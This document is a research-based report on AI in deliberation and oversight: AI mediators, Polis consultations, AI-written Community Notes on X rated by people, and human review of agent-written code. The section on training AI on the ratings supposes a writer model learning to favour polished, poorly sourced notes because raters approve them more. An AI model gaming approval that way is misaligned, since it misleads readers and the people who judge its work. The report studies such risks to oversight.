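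Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points. One person in the minority joining the majority adds 40 points, so this rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60% of rounds.

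Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not rise. Reading other people's views was apparently not enough to increase agreement. But agreement also rose when a human mediator's statement was preferred to the machine's, so the effect may come from having a mediator of any kind.

To check how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used software to place each text on a scale between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Participants nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The scale measures only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could score well without including any of the minority's reasons.

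The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises real assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in the spring of 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
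|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the AI's statements and the direction in which people's views shifted, though their test could have missed a modest one. The study had no parallel assembly without AI, so some of the change may have come from spending an hour a week thinking about politics. The sessions also left out the expert testimony that real assemblies hear.

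None of these discussions led to a binding decision, so participants had little reason to misrepresent their views. If a real policy depended on the result, a lobby group could coach its members to exaggerate their opinions or to attack every compromise in their critiques. Nobody has tested how well the AI mediator would work under those conditions.

### From five people to a thousand

The experiments tested groups of up to five, so they offer no direct evidence about mass deliberation. Tessler and colleagues point out that newer language models can process a thousand opinions at once. Participants would have little extra work, since each would still write one opinion and read a few statements. But a statement that a thousand people can endorse may have little content, and no participant could check whether it reflects what the others wrote.

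Some of the developers have since proposed building agreement in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI mediator would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time into ten cluster statements, and combine those into one. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find.

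Deliberating in layers could let a minority position win. Suppose 1,000 people sit at tables of ten, with ten tables in each cluster. If each level simply followed its majority, a position with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters would win with only 216 supporters. Random seating makes such an uneven distribution unlikely, and the AI mediator gives minorities some weight, but whoever assigns people to tables could still influence the result.

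### Three objections

Participants may trust the AI mediator because they wrongly believe that it is neutral. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a 2025 letter to Science, discussed in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. They suggest that participants may have misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method and how the models were tuned. People knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they may be more willing to accept a proposal from something that appears to have no motive.

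The developers respond by making fairness open to inspection. The voting rule is explicit and gives each predicted ranking equal weight. A future version could also show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes, which would deal with errors like the one about Eve. The system would still not be neutral, because someone has to choose the rule. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Palomo Hernández's argument that the system's goal, training data and method of combining views all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The developers accept that a different rule could give minorities more influence. Researchers could test how much the appearance of neutrality matters by showing people identical statements randomly labelled as written by a human or an AI.

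Other critics argue that agreeing on a text is not deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods, each dealing only with the machine. These citizens might agree on a text without learning to respect or trust anyone who disagrees with them. Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants' attitudes towards one another changed.

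They reply that privacy has benefits too. Confident speakers can't dominate, and people may be franker when nobody is judging them. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. A group statement can also record a disagreement, which gives a later meeting something definite to discuss. These are good reasons to use the machine as one stage of an assembly, and its developers say it should be part of a larger process. The experiments give much less reason to replace conversation with it, because none of them compared it with people talking in a room. Participants without a mediator only read and rated each other's paragraphs.

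In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to any attempt to improve assemblies with technology. They argue that assemblies already separate citizens from the parties, unions and movements through which people exercise power. In their view, treating size or cost as the problem to solve diverts attention from that separation and makes public debate depend on a few large technology companies. They also object to the experiments' use of AI-generated questions. A language model wrote 10,000 questions based on 175 written by the researchers, who then removed unsuitable ones.

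The developers respond that the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend or reject, and that existing organisations could use it, for example to draft a party's platform. The objection is weaker if a union uses the machine to settle its own demands, because the technology would then serve collective politics. It is much stronger when a government chooses the question, consults citizens one by one and is free to ignore the answer, none of which a better mediator would change.

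### Polis in Taiwan

Governments have more experience with Polis, an online platform simpler than the Habermas Machine. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software groups people who vote alike. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains, it can then identify statements that have high approval across the groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

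The best-known case began when Uber's arrival in Taiwan set off a dispute with taxi drivers. In 2015 three ministries asked vTaiwan, a consultation project started by civic-minded programmers, to address it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) reports that the organisers invited groups such as taxi and Uber drivers and reached other citizens through social media. About 3,000 people took part over four weeks, and their points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting that August, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*.

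A new taxi regulation followed. Audrey Tang, who led the process and later became digital minister, said it allowed any company to apply to run a fleet without yellow cars, using an app that shows the driver's name and number plate. The dispute continued, though popular accounts often leave this out. Fortune (2016) reported that the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million in December 2016. In April 2019, about 5,000 Uber drivers protested against a rule that would make car-rental services charge by the hour or day and return their cars to the garage after each trip. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) described the rule as an attempt to exclude Uber. The consultation helped officials find a workable rule for app-based taxis, but it did not bind the legislature or resolve the conflicting interests of the two groups of drivers.

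Polis may also have made opinion look more divided than it was. *Sorting a Public?* reanalysed the Uber data and found that the algorithm had sorted people into two camps, roughly for and against Uber, although their comments and votes suggested more varied positions. Polis groups people by their votes, not the text of their comments, so it can miss reasons that two camps share.

Much larger groups have since used Polis. vTaiwan has used it on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants in total. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines 119 Polis conversations. The largest, organised by the German political movement Aufstehen, drew 33,547 people, who cast over two million votes, or about 60 each. At this size, Polis lets many people take part, but they exchange few arguments.

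Some organisers make up for this by adding meetings. Austria's 2022 climate assembly met over six weekends and received the results of five Polis conversations. At a vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation in December 2024, participants met face to face to discuss the five statements that had divided people most online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) found that many of them changed their opinions, including 30% even on the most entrenched issue it describes, whether the market should deal with AI's impact on industry. In this arrangement, software finds the disagreements for people to discuss in person, so more people can take part online without making the meeting larger.

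### A million votes in Bowling Green

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, asked residents what the area should be like in 2050. The county has about 150,000 people and expects rapid growth. *We Asked. You answered*, the final report, records that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on Polis in 33 days. They submitted about 4,000 ideas. Sensemaker, a Google tool that runs on the company's Gemini language model, sorted the ideas into topics and wrote summaries.

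About 5% of the county took part, a high turnout for a local consultation. The organisers stored no demographic data, however, so nobody can check whether the participants resembled the rest of the county. The average participant cast 131 votes, judging about 3% of the ideas. The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, told the Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback. That figure covers only the residents who voted on those ideas, and may differ from the view of the whole county.

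The report advised readers to verify the AI's conclusions before using them in decisions. Eight groups of volunteers, who had started work before the consultation, reviewed the results and combined them with their own ideas. A local strategy firm and a steering committee then merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities, which they presented to the county's governing body in April 2026.

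The BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) includes the riverfront but does not mention traffic on Scottsville Road or flooding, although the consultation report listed both among the subjects residents agreed on. The volunteers may have had good reasons to leave them out of a 25-year vision. But the plan doesn't link its priorities to the votes, so residents can't tell which ones came from the public and which from the volunteers.

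These subjects could still enter the county's land-use policy. Planning staff have re-sorted the votes into the categories of a formal plan and marked where residents agree and disagree. The Warren County Planning Commission announced in its *Summer 2026 Newsletter* that it would hold face-to-face meetings and surveys from August until the end of the year, and it expects to finish the plan by the end of 2027. On that schedule, turning the roughly month-long online consultation into policy will have taken nearly three years.

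Google's Jigsaw unit and the Napolitan Institute have begun a national version of the Kentucky project, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project*. The software can handle more participants, but the Kentucky project also depended on local volunteers and on officials who had planned to use the results. A national project needs equivalent support, or its results will go unused.

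### Whether citizens become better at deliberating

A consultation can produce useful recommendations without making citizens better at forming them. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that assemblies also train people to reason, listen, tolerate conflict and form a shared judgment, and that these abilities weaken without practice. They call a tool complementary if people keep the ability after they stop using it, as with someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus, and competitive if it leaves people less able without it.

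They therefore consider translation and transcription almost harmless, because participants learn little from doing either. A first summary by AI does some harm but may be worth it if participants then question and revise it. They object to AI doing the central work itself. One facilitator told them that sorting ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and others had noticed participants lose energy when AI took over. They think Polis could complement meetings but would be a poor substitute for them, and they doubt that using the Habermas Machine counts as deliberation.

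They are even more critical of AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) explores this option because AI can now combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still find time to read, write and return. Delegation would remove that limit, along with the part of the process in which people examine their own views and hear from others.

These judgments rest mostly on reasoning. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of the tools have been tested as their own definition requires, by taking the tool away and seeing what people can do. They cite experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues in which people did worse after losing access to AI, but those experiments tested fractions and reading comprehension. A direct test would randomly assign people to the Habermas Machine or to a facilitated discussion, then have them all discuss a new question without AI some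 weeks later.

One of the paper's favourable examples is a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each participant received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. The tool came from Dembrane, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. A facilitator who spent the day with 40 people can notice when a summary leaves something out, but nobody can do that from memory for the 4,000 ideas and million votes collected in Bowling Green. The organisers there published the full data set, so residents with the time and skill can check the AI's summaries against the votes.

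## Platform data on AI-written fact-checks that people rate

In Bowling Green, checking the AI's summaries was optional. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, lets AIs write corrections to misleading posts, but the public sees a correction only if enough people rate it helpful.

X's Community Notes programme began in 2021 without AI. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, it appears under the post for everyone. If raters reject it, X marks it as not helpful. Until one of these happens, only contributors can see it. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the programme's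 staff, cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The core of the scoring algorithm, as Li, De and colleagues describe it in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), predicts each rating with a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm estimates the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, without any information about anyone's politics, but Li and Bakker note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that the resulting scale closely matches political ideology. Negative values correspond to the left and positive values to the right.

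Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and every rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Ten people rate each of three notes:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Total support | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | −0.1 | 0.2 |
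| C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

Note A has more support than note B but a lower score, because its viewpoint alone accounts for its ratings. The sum is 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for raters on the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for those on the right. Note B has some support on both sides, which viewpoint can't explain, so the algorithm attributes it to helpfulness.

The real algorithm also pulls each helpfulness score towards zero, so a note can't score highly on a handful of ratings. If this pull had the weight of five ratings, a note that would otherwise score 0.5 would score 0.25 after five ratings and 0.45 after 45. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X shows it.

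### AI writes and people rate

In September 2025, X began accepting Community Notes from AI accounts, which outside developers can build and run. Only people can rate notes, so AI and human notes compete for the same raters' approval. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, argue that people trust the system because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. AI can quickly gather widely available information and cover obscure claims that volunteers never check. People are better at covering breaking news and specialist subjects, and at judging how readers will understand a post.

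This is a stronger check than having one employee approve an AI's drafts, because a single careless rater cannot publish a note. X also limits how much AI accounts can write. A new account must first submit 50 test notes that have working links, contain no abuse and pass an automated check that they address the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes shown minus the number rejected, divided by the total, so an account that submits many poor notes loses most of its allowance. An established account with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

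### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker built an AI system that writes fact-checking notes and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok, the language model built into X, to search for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was justified and write it. The AI published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together the notes received 108,169 ratings.

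The AI did worse on the raw figures, with X showing 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but it had also started later. X offered the AI a post only after enough users had flagged that post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI's had 22, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

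Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they modelled individual ratings instead of whether X showed the note, since a late note gets fewer ratings but each of them can still be favourable. The model accounted for the rater's viewpoint and for differences between individual raters and notes. Among raters near the political centre, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, they kept only the 13,721 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged competing notes, and ran X's algorithm again. The average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, but the share of notes that X would have shown did not differ significantly between the two groups.

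AI notes had a small advantage. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note did better 16% of the time, and the human note did better 13% of the time. The advantage also varied with raters' politics. In a version of the model that sorts raters into three groups, AI notes gained about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X requires agreement across viewpoints before it shows a note, so a gain mostly on one side helps less than a broad one.

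Raters considered the AI's notes better sourced and less argumentative than human notes. The AI notes' most distinctive fault was being "not needed", which raters chose in an average of 37% of the ratings that noted a fault, compared with 26% for human notes. AI notes often drew this complaint because they corrected a joke or an opinion. X labels AI notes, so these ratings may also reflect what people think of AI.

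### Why the studies disagree

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, covers the whole programme from September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes, or 7.4%. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

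The choice of posts could account for the whole difference in how often X shows AI and human notes, so AI notes are not necessarily twice as good. AI accounts choose from posts that users have flagged, while people can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone sees. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X showed 18% of the human notes, the same share as for AI notes in Purnell's. Human notes apparently also succeed about twice as often on posts of this kind as they do overall.

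The advantage of AI notes is better supported when only notes that reached a verdict are counted. Li and Bakker's figures imply that raters approved 92% of these AI notes and 81% of the human ones. AI notes seem less likely to be rejected, though the gap is about half as large as in Purnell's data.

The Columbia Journalism Review found no clear difference. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human notes. The three studies counted different notes:

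| | AI notes | Human notes | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One writer, November 2025 to January 2026 | On the same set of posts | Individual ratings, and scores from shared raters | AI slightly better |
| Purnell | 24 accounts, September 2025 to March 2026 | All on X | Share of all notes shown | AI twice as high |
| CJR | Eight accounts, September to early November 2025 | Written over the same period | Approval among notes with a rating | No clear difference |

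CJR left out undecided notes, which explains why it did not find a twofold gap. But Purnell found an AI advantage among decided notes in every month, so this can't explain why CJR found no gap at all. A likelier reason is that CJR looked so early. By Purnell's count, AI accounts had written only about 1,750 notes by the end of October, and perhaps 350 of them had been decided. CJR also found that some bots did much better than others, so one or two weak bots could have pulled down the average.

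Purnell's human group probably includes some bots, because Purnell identified AI writers by how their accounts had enrolled. CJR mentions an account outside the official AI programme that posted more than 50,000 warnings about deceptive websites in a year. Notes from an account like this would count as human.

### More notes for the same raters

AI can increase the number of notes but not the number of people who rate them. In Purnell's data, 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes still had no verdict. Many such notes have plenty of ratings, although CJR calls them unrated. Miller and colleagues report that 46% of undecided notes in June 2026 had at least ten ratings but still lacked the agreement among raters that X requires. The other 54% had fewer than ten ratings.

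More raters would therefore solve only part of the problem. Purnell estimates that if 7,040 neglected AI notes were fully rated, X would show about 6,200 of them, in addition to the 5,673 it had already shown. This assumes that they would succeed as often as notes that had received a verdict. But Purnell's figures also imply that X's algorithm had blocked about 15,500 AI notes because their support came mostly from one side. If the neglected notes were shown, rejected and blocked in the same proportions as the rest, X would show only 26% of them, or about 1,800.

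The need for agreement also blocks accurate notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that the Los Angeles mayoral vote count was rigged. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it. Both people and AI submitted notes, but none passed. Better drafts or more raters will not help much if one side rejects the correction itself.

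X uses its raters' time more efficiently by being more selective about which notes they see. Its own AI, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface as outside developers. One model predicts which posts could get a note that raters will approve. Language models then draft notes, and other models filter out the weak ones. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

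In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Its success is partly due to timing, which had worked against Li and Bakker's AI. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before it admitted AI writers, and people still approve every one.

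Raters have less influence, however, over which posts get attention. In the largest group of posts available to AI writers, the prediction model discarded 83%, including about a quarter of the posts on which a human note succeeded. Volunteers can still write notes on the discarded posts, but this safeguard works only if they keep doing so. On 42% of the posts with a published note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but some may have stopped looking for posts to correct. Purnell found that human output held steady until March 2026, when AI still wrote only about an eighth of new notes.

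AI note writing is also concentrated among a few operators. Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) that an AI account had become the most prolific contributor by November 2025. In May 2026, Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, and attributed this to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta reported in October that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers. Raters still decide which notes appear, but a flaw in one company's software can now affect more than half of the published notes.

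Even a note that raters never approve can do harm. In October 2025 an AI account proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. According to CJR, screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a since-deleted post. There are more chances for this to happen as AI writes more drafts.

### Asking more of each rater

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which give people more influence over the text. An experienced contributor flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

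People's feedback improved the AI notes on average, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X showed only 1.8% of these AI notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The 1.8% figure counts every version as a separate note, which lowers the rate, but even if each version shown was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts got a published note.

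A collaborative note attracted a median of five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human one. Each revision also has to collect new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward and notifying the original raters when a note changes. The posts may also have been harder, since 77% of them had no other note. Still, this arrangement gives volunteers more say over the wording but uses more of their time, which is the programme's scarcest resource.

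### Fluent notes with poor sources

Human approval is a useful check only if raters notice mistakes. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 634 health notes that raters had approved before X admitted AI writers. They used an AI model to check the sources, and it classified about 11% of the notes as citing irrelevant sources and another 14% as misrepresenting relevant ones. One note responded to a false claim that the American Heart Association had found irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. It cited a page from the association that did not mention vaccines.

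Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that the AI had judged relevant but inaccurate. They found claims that the sources did not support, misreadings, and overstated conclusions. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy.

Their evidence shows that raters approve badly sourced notes, but it doesn't show that fluent writing is the reason. Raters may not have opened the links, or may have known that a note was right despite its poor source. Researchers could isolate the effect of style by showing people the same error in plain and polished versions. The findings also don't mean that a quarter of approved notes are false, because a true statement can have a bad citation. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

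### Training AI on the ratings

Raters' mistakes matter more if AI is trained on their ratings. In 2025 Li and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note, and use those predicted ratings to calculate its helpfulness score. Training would reward the AI writer for high scores. This would encourage notes that appeal to both sides. However, they warned that it could also produce notes that are persuasive but wrong, or make all notes equally bland. They suggested also rewarding new styles and approaches.

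X now uses ratings in a similar way. One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful, and models trained on past ratings help screen the drafts.

Suppose raters approve 60% of plain notes with sound sources and 70% of polished notes with poor sources. An AI trained to win approval would learn to write the second kind. Its approval rate would rise from 60% to 70% while its accuracy fell, and any evaluation based on ratings would show an improvement.

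Training might improve accuracy, because raters also say they value good sources. The Community Writer separately checks notes about pictures and videos by comparing the post with images of the cited pages. But Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer by ratings, views and speed, not accuracy, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

Li and colleagues suggest having one AI criticise a note and another defend it, so that raters see possible flaws before they decide. Purnell proposes adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than people's. These would relieve the shortage of raters, but if they learned from past human ratings, they could repeat the human raters' mistakes. If an AI writer was trained on the same ratings, the AI raters' approval of its notes would be weak evidence that the notes were accurate.

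Independent checks of published notes would be more informative. If 10% of notes were wrong, experts could estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points by checking a random sample of 400, however many notes AI had written. Such checks will matter more if approved notes reach more people. Elon Musk has said that X will send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026).

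## Repository records of code review

One or two people usually decide whether a change to a computer program goes ahead, whereas a Community Note needs ratings from about ten. Software teams keep their code in a shared repository, often on the website GitHub. A developer who wants to alter the code submits a pull request, which shows the lines they would add and remove and explains why. Automated tests run on the new version. Colleagues read it, comment, and then approve the change, ask for revisions or reject it. Once they approve the change, someone merges it into the shared code. Open-source projects do this in public, so researchers can study millions of reviews.

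### What a reviewer looks for

Suppose a developer deletes a two-second delay from a shop's payment program because it annoys customers. One reviewer suggests a clearer name for a variable and asks for a test for failed payments. Another remembers that the delay was there because the bank blocks shops that send requests too quickly, and explains this to the developer. The developer has learned something the code doesn't mention, and three people now understand this part of the program.

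Research at Microsoft suggests that spreading knowledge through code review matters at least as much as catching bugs. According to Monperrus's summary in *The End of Code Review*, reviewers comment mostly on style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and rarely catch deep errors of logic. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

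An AI can review code that somebody else wrote, much as AI Consult checks a clinician's notes. An AI agent can also write the code and submit the pull request, and people then have to catch its mistakes. In some pull requests, one AI reviews code that another wrote.

### Who reviews the code that agents write

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looks for human involvement in AIDev, a public data set that records whether an agent or a person wrote each pull request. It covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. Of these pull requests, 61% had no review on record. AI did all the reviewing in 59% of those that were reviewed.

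These figures need a comparison, because people's pull requests often go unreviewed too. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds within the same projects:

| | Agent-written, all popular projects | Agent-written, matched projects | Human-written, matched projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI only | 59% | 58% | 53% |
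| Of those reviewed: by people only | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed: by both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Any recorded human review, out of all | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the matched projects, people reviewed agent-written and human-written code about equally often. The high overall share of agent-written pull requests with no recorded review comes from the other projects, where the share, calculated by subtraction, was 74%. Some of these projects may have only one active developer, and so no one else to review the code.

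The content of people's reviews differed more. Instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failing test, made up 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with 2% on human-written ones. The study counts most of the remaining comments as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it overstates how much people evaluated the code.

The record can also understate how much review took place. A project's maintainer may read every line and merge the change without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues had to count these changes as unreviewed. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Their data show how often people left visible evidence of a review, which is a weaker measure of oversight than how often people checked the code.

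Practice has also changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a different collection of projects, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then become more careful.

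### Why studies of the same data disagree

Many researchers have used AIDev, but their findings conflict on basic facts. Some found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, while one study found higher acceptance for two of the agents, Claude and Codex. Some found that agents make larger changes than people, and others found that they make smaller ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the agents, projects and cut-offs each study uses.

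The choice of agents could reverse a study's result. Suppose projects merge 70% of people's pull requests, 90% of those from an agent that mostly corrects documentation, and 50% of those from an agent that attempts new features. If the first agent supplies four-fifths of the agent pull requests in a study, the combined acceptance rate for agents is 82% and they appear to outperform people. If the second supplies four-fifths, the rate is 58% and they appear to do worse. Documentation fixes also tend to be shorter than new features, so the choice of agents would affect whether agents seem to write small or large changes.

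Findings about code review depend on definitions as well as samples. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it could count as a reviewer, because they checked code they didn't write, or as the author checking their own work. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had called on the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether independent review is more or less common for agents' code than for people's therefore depends on how researchers classify that developer.

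The stricter definition seems better for oversight purposes. When a colleague reviews human-written code, the person who wrote it has already thought it through, but a developer who checks an agent's code may be the first human to do so.

Studies also disagree about the trend over time. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their finding of growing review with work by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests receive a human review but each review becomes lighter. In that case, counting reviewed pull requests would make oversight appear to improve while it was becoming shallower.

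### What AI reviewers raise and what they miss

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI comments, covering 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and 2025. The researchers used conversations attached to particular lines of code so that they could see whether the code's author then changed those lines.

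More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. People did this too, but when they reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments sought to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed a component. Another 4% to 6% passed on knowledge, such as by pointing to an existing file that the author could follow. AI reviewers almost never did either. They wrote about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) per line of code under review, compared with four for people reviewing other people's code.

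Authors adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI suggested. The percentages hide how much AI contributed in total:

| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions made | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | About 14,600 | About 14,500 |
| Not adopted | About 73,400 | About 11,200 |

Developers adopted as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people. For each AI suggestion they adopted, they sorted through or ignored more than six others. Whether the adopted suggestions are worth that effort depends on how long it takes to recognise a bad one, which the records don't include.

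The adoption rate also misses some of the benefit. In a sample of unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, 29% were wrong, but in another 24% the AI had found a real problem that the developer fixed differently. Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly longer and more complex than adopted human ones did. This could mean poorer code, or that AI more often proposed extra error checks, which add branches to a program. Only six of the 111 code measures that Zhong and colleagues compared differed significantly.

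When people reviewed agent-written code, their conversations were 11.8% longer than on human-written code (roughly 2.0 comments instead of 1.8). This is a modest amount of extra work per conversation, but the total grows when agents write many more pull requests. Questions about the code's purpose made up 17% of opening comments on agent-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Reviewers may have found the agents' code clearer, or seen little point in asking an agent what it had meant.

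### How developers answer an AI reviewer

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. They used an AI model to sort 31,073 replies from 239 projects, after checking that it largely agreed with their own classification of a sample. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% started a discussion among people.

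These are only the comments that developers answered, out of nearly 333,000. The rejection rate could be too high, because a developer who agrees with a comment can simply fix the code, while one who disagrees may feel the need to explain. It could also be too low, because developers may ignore comments they consider worthless. The figures are better evidence of why developers reject AI comments than of how often they do.

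| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43% |
| The developer had chosen the imperfect solution deliberately | 24% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18% |
| The suggestion was outside the purpose of the pull request | 10% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 5% |

In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling, and the developer replied that the program was a prototype and didn't need it. The advice was sound in general but wrong for that stage of the project.

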